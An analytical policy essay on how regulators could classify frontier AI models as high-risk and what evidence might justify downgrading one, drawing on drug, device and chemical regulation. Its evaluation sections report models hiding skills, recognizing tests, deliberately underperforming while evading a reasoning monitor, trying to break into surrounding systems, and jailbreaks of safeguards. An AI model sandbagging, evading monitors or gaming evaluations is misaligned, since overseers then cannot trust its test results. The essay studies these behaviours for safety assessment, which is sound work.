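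Biden's order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations for reporting to the government, and a much lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order.

| US measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would mean for M |
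|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Reporting and disclosure, with no way to a lower class |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Due to take effect in January 2027 | The same |
| Trump's June 2026 order | In effect | Voluntary testing before release |
| SAFE AI Act | House draft | Government testing, and possibly a blocked release |
| Bill by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Being drafted | Possibly a blocked release, which the company could challenge in court |
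| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Permission needed before release |

The three federal proposals mostly concern whether a company may release a model, while in the EU, M's maker can sell M while it contests the classification. Of the three proposals, only the MONITOR Act would keep M off the market if tests were inconclusive. Under the other two, the government would have to judge M too dangerous before blocking it.

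### Britain and China

The United Kingdom has relied on voluntary cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests models that companies agree to share and has no power to stop a release. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. Regulators had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. The requirement depends on what the service does, so a small chatbot can need registration while a much larger model in a company laboratory does not.

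A technical standard from 2024 sets numerical pass marks for the assessment, which the EU procedure lacks. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 test questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. M's maker would therefore know in advance what score it needed. But most of the test concerns forbidden content, such as material the government considers subversive, so M could pass even if it could help someone attack a power grid.

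## Evidence that a model is not dangerous

A developer that wants to rebut the EU's presumption has to work out for itself what evidence might persuade the Commission. The closest precedents are the decisions developers make about their own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary policy that calls for stricter safeguards on models with dangerous capabilities, and in 2025 all three added safeguards to models they had not confirmed were dangerous.

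### Company policies that presume danger

Anthropic's policy in 2025 required the company to show that a new model fell short of each dangerous capability, and to act as though the model had the capability if the evidence was inconclusive. That May it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has stronger protections against theft of the model and against its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model could help a novice make such a weapon. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not found that the model could give such help.

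OpenAI rates models High or Critical in three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that a High rating in either of the first two requires tighter security and, for release, safeguards against misuse. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version came out in September 2025, sets alert thresholds below the capabilities that worry the company. In August 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. The company added protections while it kept testing.

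Companies and legislators define danger differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Rep. Trahan's bill sets the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion. A test that shows a model is safe by OpenAI's definition might therefore not be enough under the bill.

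OpenAI announced these ratings in the second half of 2026:

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (July) | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | High | Critical | High |

The July ratings come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the November ratings come from Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the High rating in biology as a precaution that laboratory studies might change. The Critical rating for cyberattacks also began as a precaution. OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, two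 days before release.

Acting on the suspicion raised computing costs and delayed training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The company also paused some training for two weeks and held back one large training run until August 28, though the break-in at Hugging Face was part of the reason for both.

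Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, added regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. In an update that April, Anthropic noted that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8.

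Uncertainty about a model's danger now has less weight in Anthropic's classifications than it did in 2025. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". In May 2025, that much uncertainty was enough for Anthropic to put Opus 4 in the stricter class.

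The news site gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement now bias these decisions toward finding that a model has not crossed a threshold. That is a fair criticism of the labels but a weaker one of the safeguards, because Anthropic introduced protective measures in response to both thresholds. Similarly, Anthropic (2026) found in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective, and published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. A company can take such precautions voluntarily, but under a law the label would usually determine which duties apply.

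### Whether any model has moved down

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have lowered the classification of a released model. Anthropic did release a new small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, under ASL-2 in October 2025 while its larger models stayed under ASL-3. OpenAI treated even Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, as High.

The companies have loosened safeguards without changing the model's risk class. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Fable, which has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is limited to vetted organizations. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut those blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. The evidence for the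 change was about the filter, and Anthropic did not have to show that the model was less dangerous.

A company also has little reason to seek a lower classification under its own policy, because it has already built the safeguards and its next model will probably need them.

### Failing a dangerous-capability evaluation

The most direct evidence for lowering a model's classification is its failure at a dangerous task after a serious attempt. OpenAI uses four sets of questions to judge whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. All four test laboratory troubleshooting, which the company considers one of the main obstacles for novices. OpenAI bases the threshold on human experts' scores.

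| Test | Questions | Expert mark | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra beat the mark on three of the four, so OpenAI kept it in the High class. The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal would otherwise look like ignorance. On the multiple-choice test, 16 of the 60 answers were such refusals, and counting them moved Astra from below the mark to above it. A regulator that accepted raw scores would reward developers for training their models to refuse test questions.

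Failing such a test is stronger evidence that a model is not dangerous than passing it is evidence that the model is dangerous. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, but one that can answer them may not be much help either. OpenAI thinks two of the four tests may be saturated, meaning that strong models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. It has already retired two older cyberattack tests for that reason. A developer whose model passes a saturated test needs stronger evidence that the model is not dangerous, which usually costs more to get.

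A failed attempt is also evidence only that the model did not succeed with that amount of effort. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 hacking challenges. Astra solved 86, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra more time, the source code of a widely used, hardened browser, and up to 64 copies of itself to work with. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's result alone, it could have concluded that Astra was below Critical.

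In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a skill and then tried to recover it. Better prompts brought the skill back on multiple-choice questions. On programming tasks, which are more like the abilities that regulators worry about, only further training recovered the skill from the models that hid it best. An evaluator who can only prompt a model may therefore miss abilities that someone with its weights could find. OpenAI partly addresses this by running its hardest biology tests on a version of the model trained not to refuse.

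Tools that appear after the test can also raise a model's ability. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei et al., 2025) found that an attacker with eight hours on one high-end chip, less than $50 of rented computing, could improve a hacking agent's score on one benchmark by more than 40%. If M's weights are public, its maker's tests should include improvements of this kind, with a margin for ones nobody has thought of yet.

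Tests can also overstate a model's danger. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in its training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then succeeded with a different one that it remembered. OpenAI built a replacement benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor.

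Tests of this kind take fairly few resources to run once they exist. Comparing the results with experts' takes more, requiring 36 virologists for one of OpenAI's tests and 19 scientists for another. Outside testers can also work quickly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes getting access on October 26, sending preliminary findings four days later and delivering a final report on November 13, four days before the launch. That schedule leaves time to run existing tests but hardly any to develop new ones.

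### Trials with people

An uplift trial compares people who use a model with people who don't, to measure how much the model helps. It tests for danger more directly than a question set does, because a model that can answer the questions correctly may explain the answers badly, and a novice may not know what to ask.

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had people with basic backgrounds write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic judged this too close to a dangerous level to rule one out. The groups were small, and each average had a margin of about 13 points. Within those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or above 6, so the trial couldn't show whether the model was dangerous.

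*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory work, not just plan it. In this randomized trial, 153 novices in a real laboratory attempted a series of tasks that stand in for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI help finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and AI help raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

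This trial is probably the best published evidence that a capable model was less dangerous than its test scores implied, and it is the kind of study OpenAI has in mind when it suggests laboratory work could change Astra's biology rating. But only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It ran from June to August 2025 and the results came out in early 2026, by which time the companies had newer models. If a downgrade for M depended on a similar trial, M might be close to obsolete by the time the results came out.

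For CB-2 the comparison has to involve experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from November 2026. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said that without Mythos 5.2, 16 hours wouldn't have been enough for them to finish a task about viruses that infect bacteria, and 14 of 16 said the same of a task about rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were.

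Anthropic left Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but objects that nobody outside the company knows what result would have put the model at CB-2. GAO made the same complaint about "potential for abuse" in drug scheduling. An uplift trial is much more useful as evidence for lowering a classification if the regulator sets the numerical threshold before the trial starts. The accuracy targets for IDx's trial of its eye software were set in advance in this way.

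### Similarity to a model already judged safe

M's maker wants to argue from similarity. This kind of evidence takes the least work to produce because somebody else has already done most of it. OpenAI made a strong argument of this type in August 2025, when it released the weights of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. Even then it did worse than o3, a model OpenAI had rated below High.

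The comparison was persuasive because the reference model had its own rating and OpenAI compared it with the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that its researchers could make, which is what a hostile user might build. M's maker does not yet have either kind of evidence. M's rival is on sale but has no rating, and M has been tested only in its current form.

Comparing new models with earlier ones can also let standards drift, as happened with hip implants. Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies handled this fairly well by requiring a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed, which they defined partly as a fourfold increase in effective computing power. If each model were compared only with its immediate predecessor, three successive 3.9-fold increases would multiply computing power by 59 without reaching the threshold. Under Anthropic's rule, the second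 increase would already require a full assessment. The policies also required one after six months of improvements to a model, which covers tools added later.

A regulator still can't infer that two models are similar from their release dates or product names. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how AISI tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards off in a simulated company network it had built without deliberate weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, completed 11 attempts before an infrastructure fault stopped the 12th, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

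### Safeguards that hold under attack

A developer can also concede that its model has dangerous capabilities and argue that its safeguards prevent anyone from using them. Developers support this argument by hiring people and using other models to try to break the safeguards.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's test of filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by about 24%. In an earlier round, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a stricter prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that gets the model to answer every forbidden question. Anthropic then opened a public challenge with a more practical version. Within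 about a week, four of 339 participants got through all the levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Costs have grown since then. One part of OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra used about 200,000 hours of A100-class chip time, which would cost perhaps $200,000 to $400,000 to rent. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see which layer of defense had stopped each attempt. Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate work. SecureBio found that Astra refused 83% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed only 95% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

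An evaluator has to test each layer of safeguards separately. SecureBio switched off the outer filters on an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra and found that the model itself rarely refused requests on one benchmark, unlike earlier models. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. The early version had refused every request when all the layers were on, so testing only the finished product would have missed the fault.

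Even perfect results on safeguard tests would not lower M's class in the EU, because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to lower it. The companies' policies work the same way. OpenAI rates a model's capability first, then assesses whether the safeguards are good enough for that rating.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs *n* attacks on a model's safeguards and none succeeds. If each attack independently had a probability *p* of success, the chance of no successes would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the safeguards' failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

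| Clean trials | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the last row to about 47,000. Automated attacks are affordable at this scale, since 30,000 trials at $2 each would cost $60,000. Trials with people would be too expensive. If each took an expert 16 hours at $100 an hour, 30,000 would cost $48 million.

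The rule bounds the failure rate without any prior estimate of how likely the model was to be dangerous. The number of incidents also depends on how many dangerous requests people make. If they made a million a year and M failed on 1 in 10,000, about 100 would succeed.

The rule assumes that each trial is a random draw from the requests that M will face. This assumption fails in real use because attackers look for requests that work and share them. In Anthropic's public challenge, one participant found a universal jailbreak even though most of the more than 300,000 chats failed.

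Trials are often not independent either. Suppose M's maker writes 100 scenarios and runs each 300 times. If success depends almost entirely on the scenario, the 30,000 results provide about as much evidence as 100 trials, which only puts the failure rate below 3%. Even with 30,000 independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 if the software that grades M's answers catches only half of the harmful ones. M will also change after the test, through updates and new tools, and the count of trials has to start again after each significant change.

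OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra. Finding no failures would have put the failure rate below 1 in 18,000, but only for similar tasks. Astra did draw flags for serious misbehavior, about half as many as Sol. OpenAI later added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Models that recognize a test

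The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

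Newer models are better at recognizing evaluations. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, which already showed them often. That makes good results harder to interpret. In one of OpenAI's tests, based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra may be better behaved, or it may have been more likely to notice the test, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

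A model could also underperform on purpose, which would make it look less dangerous than it is. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this in secret. The experiments show that Astra can underperform when told to, but not that it tends to do so on its own. Still, a regulator should hesitate to lower M's class because of low scores alone. It also has reason to want M tested after further training on the dangerous skill, which can recover abilities that a prompt doesn't.

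### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case puts these pieces of evidence into one argument, so that a reader can see which claims each piece supports. Goemans, Buhl, Schuett and colleagues (2024) published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability, called *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*. For M, the steps would look like this:

1. The overall claim is that M poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack in its stated use.
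2. M's maker lists the ways M could cause such harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One might be a novice breaking into a small company's network, and another an expert looking for unknown flaws in a hardened system.
3. For each, it chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, and argues that an attacker who got useful help from M would need M to do well on them.
4. It describes the conditions of the tests: which tools M had, how many attempts, how much computing, and whether a skilled person helped.
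5. It reports that M failed, and argues that the failures were not due to weak effort, refusals or deliberate underperformance.

The template makes gaps easier to find. A critic could accept every test result in M's case and still reject the second step because the company left out a threat, or the third because the tasks were easier or harder than real attacks. If M succeeds at the tasks, the argument fails, and the company has to rely on safeguards or show that M adds little to what attackers can already get.

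Every step has to hold, so the doubts about each one add up. If M's case depends on five independent claims and the regulator is 95% sure of each, it should be about 77% sure that all five are true. To be 95% sure overall, it would need to be about 99% sure of each. Backup arguments raise confidence, because harm then requires both the main argument and the backup to fail.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is organized much like a safety case. Its section on misaligned models makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that unknown, severe misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. The claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" instead of probabilities. This wording may honestly reflect the evidence, but a regulator with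 a 95% standard of proof would have to decide what probability each phrase represents.

M's maker would need a separate case for each kind of harm. The case might be strong for biology, if M knows little about laboratory work, and weak for hacking, if M is a good programmer. OpenAI's policy allows for this by rating each area separately. Under a law that puts the whole model in one class, the weakest case would determine M's class.

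## Stagnation: what a high default does to research and new products

A high default can cause three kinds of stagnation. Scientists may do less research on the restricted thing because each study takes more permits and money. Companies may bring out fewer new products because each one starts with extra cost or delay. Regulators may keep old classifications for decades after the facts have changed. An AI law could cause one of these without the others.

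### The research trap

A drug normally needs clinical trials to leave Schedule I, but that status makes trials harder to run. A US scientist who wants to test psilocybin on patients needs permission from the state and the university, a trial application at FDA, and a DEA registration for Schedule I research. FDA also judges the study plan for DEA, while DEA staff inspect the laboratory and run background checks on everyone who will handle the drug. A large university told GAO that it needed a separate registration for each building in a study. DEA officials said the longest delays usually come from applicants who haven't finished their paperwork.

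The annual fee looks modest at $296, according to the R Street Institute (2023), which put the average wait at 95 days from a complete application. But researchers have told the National Institute on Drug Abuse that a new registration can take more than a year, according to Marijuana Moment. Both times could be right, because the 95 days leave out the time it takes to complete the application.

Supply was a bigger obstacle for cannabis. The DEA licensed only one grower of research cannabis in roughly 50 years (JD Supra). It invited more applications in 2016, but by August 2019 it had approved none of the dozens it received (Cannabis Business Times). A company has to run its trials on the product it plans to sell, so another grower's cannabis is of limited use. GW Pharmaceuticals avoided the problem by growing its own plants in Britain.

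Scientists who can't run randomized trials often use case reports and studies of past patients instead, according to the review *Safety and Toxicology of Cannabinoids* (2015). DEA's five-part test gives little weight to that kind of evidence, so restricting a drug helps produce the weak record that is then used to justify the restriction.

Controls on a whole family of drugs can also stop work that is under way. In *Illegal Drugs Laws* (2015), the British researcher David Nutt describes developing relatives of MDMA to treat the involuntary movements of Parkinson's disease. Shops began selling similar drugs, Britain banned a broad class that included Nutt's compounds, and the project ended because some of its laboratories couldn't afford the licenses.

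### How much research it prevents

The drop in psychedelic research is the usual evidence for the trap. *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* reports that more than 40,000 people received LSD between 1950 and 1965, and that publications stayed low for decades after the 1971 prohibition. But the law wasn't the only obstacle. *The Use of Psychedelics in the Treatment of Medical Conditions* notes that some authors blame the difficulty of proving that these drugs work. A placebo is hard to disguise when the real drug causes hallucinations.

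Cannabis research grew steeply despite Schedule I. An analysis described in Filter's *Cannabis Research Has Rocketed in Recent Years, Despite Prohibition* found nearly 30,000 studies up to 2021, with the most in 2020. That count includes every kind of study worldwide, so there could still have been a shortage of American clinical trials.

GAO's figures on active research registrations are more direct. The last column below is the difference between the other two.

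| Fiscal year | All Schedule I drugs | Psilocybin | All except psilocybin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 693 | 32 | 661 |
| 2019 | 820 | 47 | 773 |
| 2020 | 832 | 65 | 767 |
| 2021 | 804 | 100 | 704 |
| 2022 | 819 | 148 | 671 |
| 2023 (to March) | 842 | 181 | 661 |

Registrations for psilocybin rose by 149, while the total for all other drugs ended where it began. Psilocybin faced the same rules as the other drugs, but it had sponsors. By 2023 two of them, Compass Pathways and the nonprofit Usona Institute, had reported that FDA had given their psilocybin treatments a designation that speeds up development.

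Research on MDMA went ahead without a drug company, but it took a lot of money and time. The Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies, a nonprofit founded in 1986, has raised over $130 million for research on psychedelics and cannabis, according to *3,4-Methylenedioxymethamphetamine (MDMA)-Assisted Therapy in Hawaii*. The DEA and FDA approved its MDMA research in 2004, and the first completed study appeared in 2011, 25 years after the group began. Schedule I therefore makes research slow and expensive rather than impossible. Drugs with rich backers can still be studied, but the studies that nobody could afford don't appear in any of these counts.

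### Two laws meant to help

The *Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act* (2022) gives DEA 60 days to approve a complete application for marijuana research or ask for more information, and 30 days to decide after receiving that information. The act also requires DEA to check every year that researchers have enough cannabis, down to specific strains (FDA Law Blog's *Cannabis Advocates High On Recent Medical Marijuana Research Legislation*). In March 2024, two of the act's sponsors complained that the agencies weren't carrying it out as Congress intended. The health department had already missed a December 2023 deadline for reporting on barriers to research, according to Cannabis Business Times.

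The act's rules apply to marijuana by name, whatever schedule it is in, so the Congressional Research Service concluded that moving marijuana to Schedule III would not loosen the research rules unless Congress changed them.

The 2025 HALT Fentanyl Act covers every Schedule I drug. A scientist who already holds a Schedule I or II research registration can start a study 30 days after notifying the attorney general, with no further DEA approval (BrainFutures, 2026). A scientist without one should get a decision within 45 days. Both routes are open only to studies that federal health, defense or veterans' agencies conduct or fund, or that use a drug with an FDA trial application in effect. One registration can cover several sites in the same city or county.

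The new routes seem to be mostly unavailable in practice. *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026), from Students for Sensible Drug Policy (SSDP), reports that the attorney general missed a January 2026 deadline for interim rules and that researchers who tried to use the 30-day notice got no help. SSDP campaigned against the act's permanent ban on fentanyl relatives, but its complaint about the missing rules is easy to check.

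The 2025 act also lets scientists continue a study when DEA adds their drug to Schedule I, but only if they already have a Schedule I registration. SSDP's *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (2026) reports that DEA used an emergency order in August 2026 to add SR-17018, an opioid compound from publicly funded research into safer treatments for pain and dependence. A laboratory studying SR-17018 without a Schedule I registration would have to stop and apply for one.

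A regulator has to weigh these losses against the harm that restrictions prevent. Medical Xpress' *Rescheduling drugs to lower risk of abuse can reduce use, dangers* (2021) summarizes a review by Caulkins and colleagues, which found that tighter scheduling can reduce use, though the underlying studies were too varied to combine. Substitution can cancel the gain. When the DEA tightened the rules on two common opioids in 2014, prescriptions for those two fell but total opioid prescriptions did not (NBER's *Tighter Regulation Lowers Targeted, but Not Overall, Opioid Use* (2020)). Restricting Model M could likewise lead its users to switch to the rival just under the threshold.

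### Fewer new products

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the Harvard Business School economist Ariel Stern compared the first medical device of each new high-risk type with later ones, using FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007. The first devices spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in review. The delay accounted for at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market, and small firms were less likely to develop the first device of a type.

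Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that they fell when FDA published objective guidelines. Much of the first device's delay therefore probably came from uncertainty about what FDA wanted, rather than from FDA having more to learn about the device. The study covers only devices that reached the market, so it can't count the ones that companies abandoned, or the injuries that a slower first review prevented.

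Lowering a device's class seems to have a much larger effect. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 types of device that FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and compared each with similar devices that did not move. Patents and new device submissions rose by 140% to 337%, depending on the comparison. Entry by firms new to FDA rose by 600%, from about one firm per device type every ten years to about seven. Firms with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced.

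The safety results are less clear. Reports of serious harm did not change consistently after the move to Class II, but Rogers's preferred comparison suggests that hospitalizations rose. These are raw counts, which Rogers could not adjust for the number of people using the devices. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Fiedler called the adverse-event results mixed in sign and somewhat noisy.

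Rogers found clearer gains for devices that moved from Class II to Class I. Hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71%, and the price of procedures using the devices fell by 32%. Rogers attributes the safety gain mainly to lawsuits, because firms lost a legal defense that came with FDA clearance. The improvement was concentrated among large firms, which have more to lose in court. The threat of lawsuits would offer less protection against an AI catastrophe, since the damage could exceed what any developer could pay.

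The FDA picked these devices because it thought lighter rules would be enough, so the results don't show what would happen if it lowered the class of a device chosen at random. They are also weak evidence about radically new products, because all the devices were established ones. Strict testing can be worthwhile for radically new products. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared device rules in the United States and Europe and estimated that American testing requirements were close to the best level for consumers, while Europe would have gained from more testing.

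The evidence on new chemicals is weaker. EPA's figures work out to roughly 1,100 notices a year before the 2016 amendment and about 250 finished reviews a year since, or 300 counting the cases still open. The amendment may not explain the whole drop, because the earlier average spans 37 years and would hide any decline that began before 2016. Since 2016, companies have also applied for exemptions about as often as they have filed full notices. And a missing notice could have been for a safer detergent or for another harmful chemical like GenX.

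### Classifications that nobody reopens

Rogers also gives evidence that classifications stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. FDA took nearly a decade to lower the class of daily-wear soft contact lenses, largely because it relied on manufacturers' confidential data. Device types moved to Class II after a company petitioned had more than twice the long-run increase in patents of those FDA chose itself. Companies seem to know which classifications are holding products back, and a regulator that relies on finding them itself will often miss them.

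A device type's age is a rough guide to whether its classification should be reopened. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II increases the share of reports that involve serious harm only if the type has been in use for less than about 30 years, and more than 80% of today's Class III types are older than that. The estimate rests on few devices, and no frontier AI model has been in use for even a decade. The same reasoning could still apply to AI, because regulators can relax rules more safely once they know how a product fails.

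### Decisions that arrive too late

Suppose M is commercially useful for 12 months and its maker applies for a downgrade the day it is released. The table shows how much of that year would be left if the decision took as long as it does in other regimes.

| Procedure | Time to a decision | Months left for M |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for a low-volume chemical | 30 days allowed | 11 |
| Exception from the EU's gatekeeper rules | 45 working days allowed | about 10 |
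| Schedule change for Epidiolex, after FDA approval | 3 months | 9 |
| De Novo request for a device | about 8 months | 4 |
| Full EPA review of a chemical | 90 days allowed, usually over 6 months | usually under 6 |
| Marijuana petition (median) | 6 years 8 months | 0 |
| Rebuttal under the EU's AI Act | no deadline | unknown |

A model may stay current for less than a year. OpenAI released two newer generations within about four months of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a review of Sol had taken as long as a De Novo request, it would have ended in March 2027, after both were released. The table also leaves out the time it takes to produce the evidence.

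A late decision can still be worthwhile if it covers more than one model. Suppose leaving the high class would save M's maker $1 million a month and the evidence costs $5 million. After an eight-month review, M has four months left, so the company would spend $5 million to save $4 million and would not apply. If the decision also covered the company's next two models for a year each, it would save $28 million in total. Late decisions also matter more for open-weight models, because people keep using their copies after the developer has moved on.

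### Who would be hit

A high default would probably harm large developers least. OpenAI kept selling models that it had rated High or Critical under its own policy, and sales of such models can pay for their testing, whereas a Schedule I drug earns its maker nothing. But OpenAI wrote that policy itself and could fit it to its release schedule. A law that required approval before each release would give it less flexibility.

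Few academics train models using anything near 10^26 operations, so duties on developers would affect them mainly through their access to models. If a law also restricted who could hold the weights of a high-risk model, a university laboratory would face something like the registration required to study Schedule I drugs.

A high default would especially affect safety researchers, because their work resembles misuse. They attack safeguards and train models on dangerous tasks to find hidden skills. Some of the best evidence for a downgrade comes from this work, so a high-risk classification that blocked it would recreate the research trap. The trap would be milder than in drug law, because M's maker could still test its own model, but regulators would lose independent evidence, which they have most reason to trust. A law that required approval before training or internal use could delay the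 maker's tests too.

A high-risk default is hardest on open-weight developers, who can't monitor users or withdraw copies. They may therefore be unable to meet duties that a company hosting its own models meets through its servers. The high-risk class could amount to a ban on publishing a model's weights unless the model is downgraded.

### What could be done about it

A deadline for regulators helps only if missing it has consequences. FDA's rule for clinical trials is a good model. A trial may generally start 30 days after the application unless FDA puts it on hold. EPA's old 90-day rule for new chemicals also let companies proceed if the agency did not act. Allowing this is safer for trials because a first trial usually involves fewer than 100 volunteers, while a new chemical can reach anyone.

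If the deadline passes without a decision, M should not get a full downgrade. In the earlier example, 5% of untested models were dangerous and the limit was 0.1%, and a missed deadline does not lower that 5%. The law could instead lift the duties that are easy to restore, such as waiting periods and routine reports, and keep those on security and serious incidents. Permission to publish the weights should never be granted by default. A 45-day limit looks workable for tests that already exist, since SecureBio needed 18 days for GPT-6.2 Astra.

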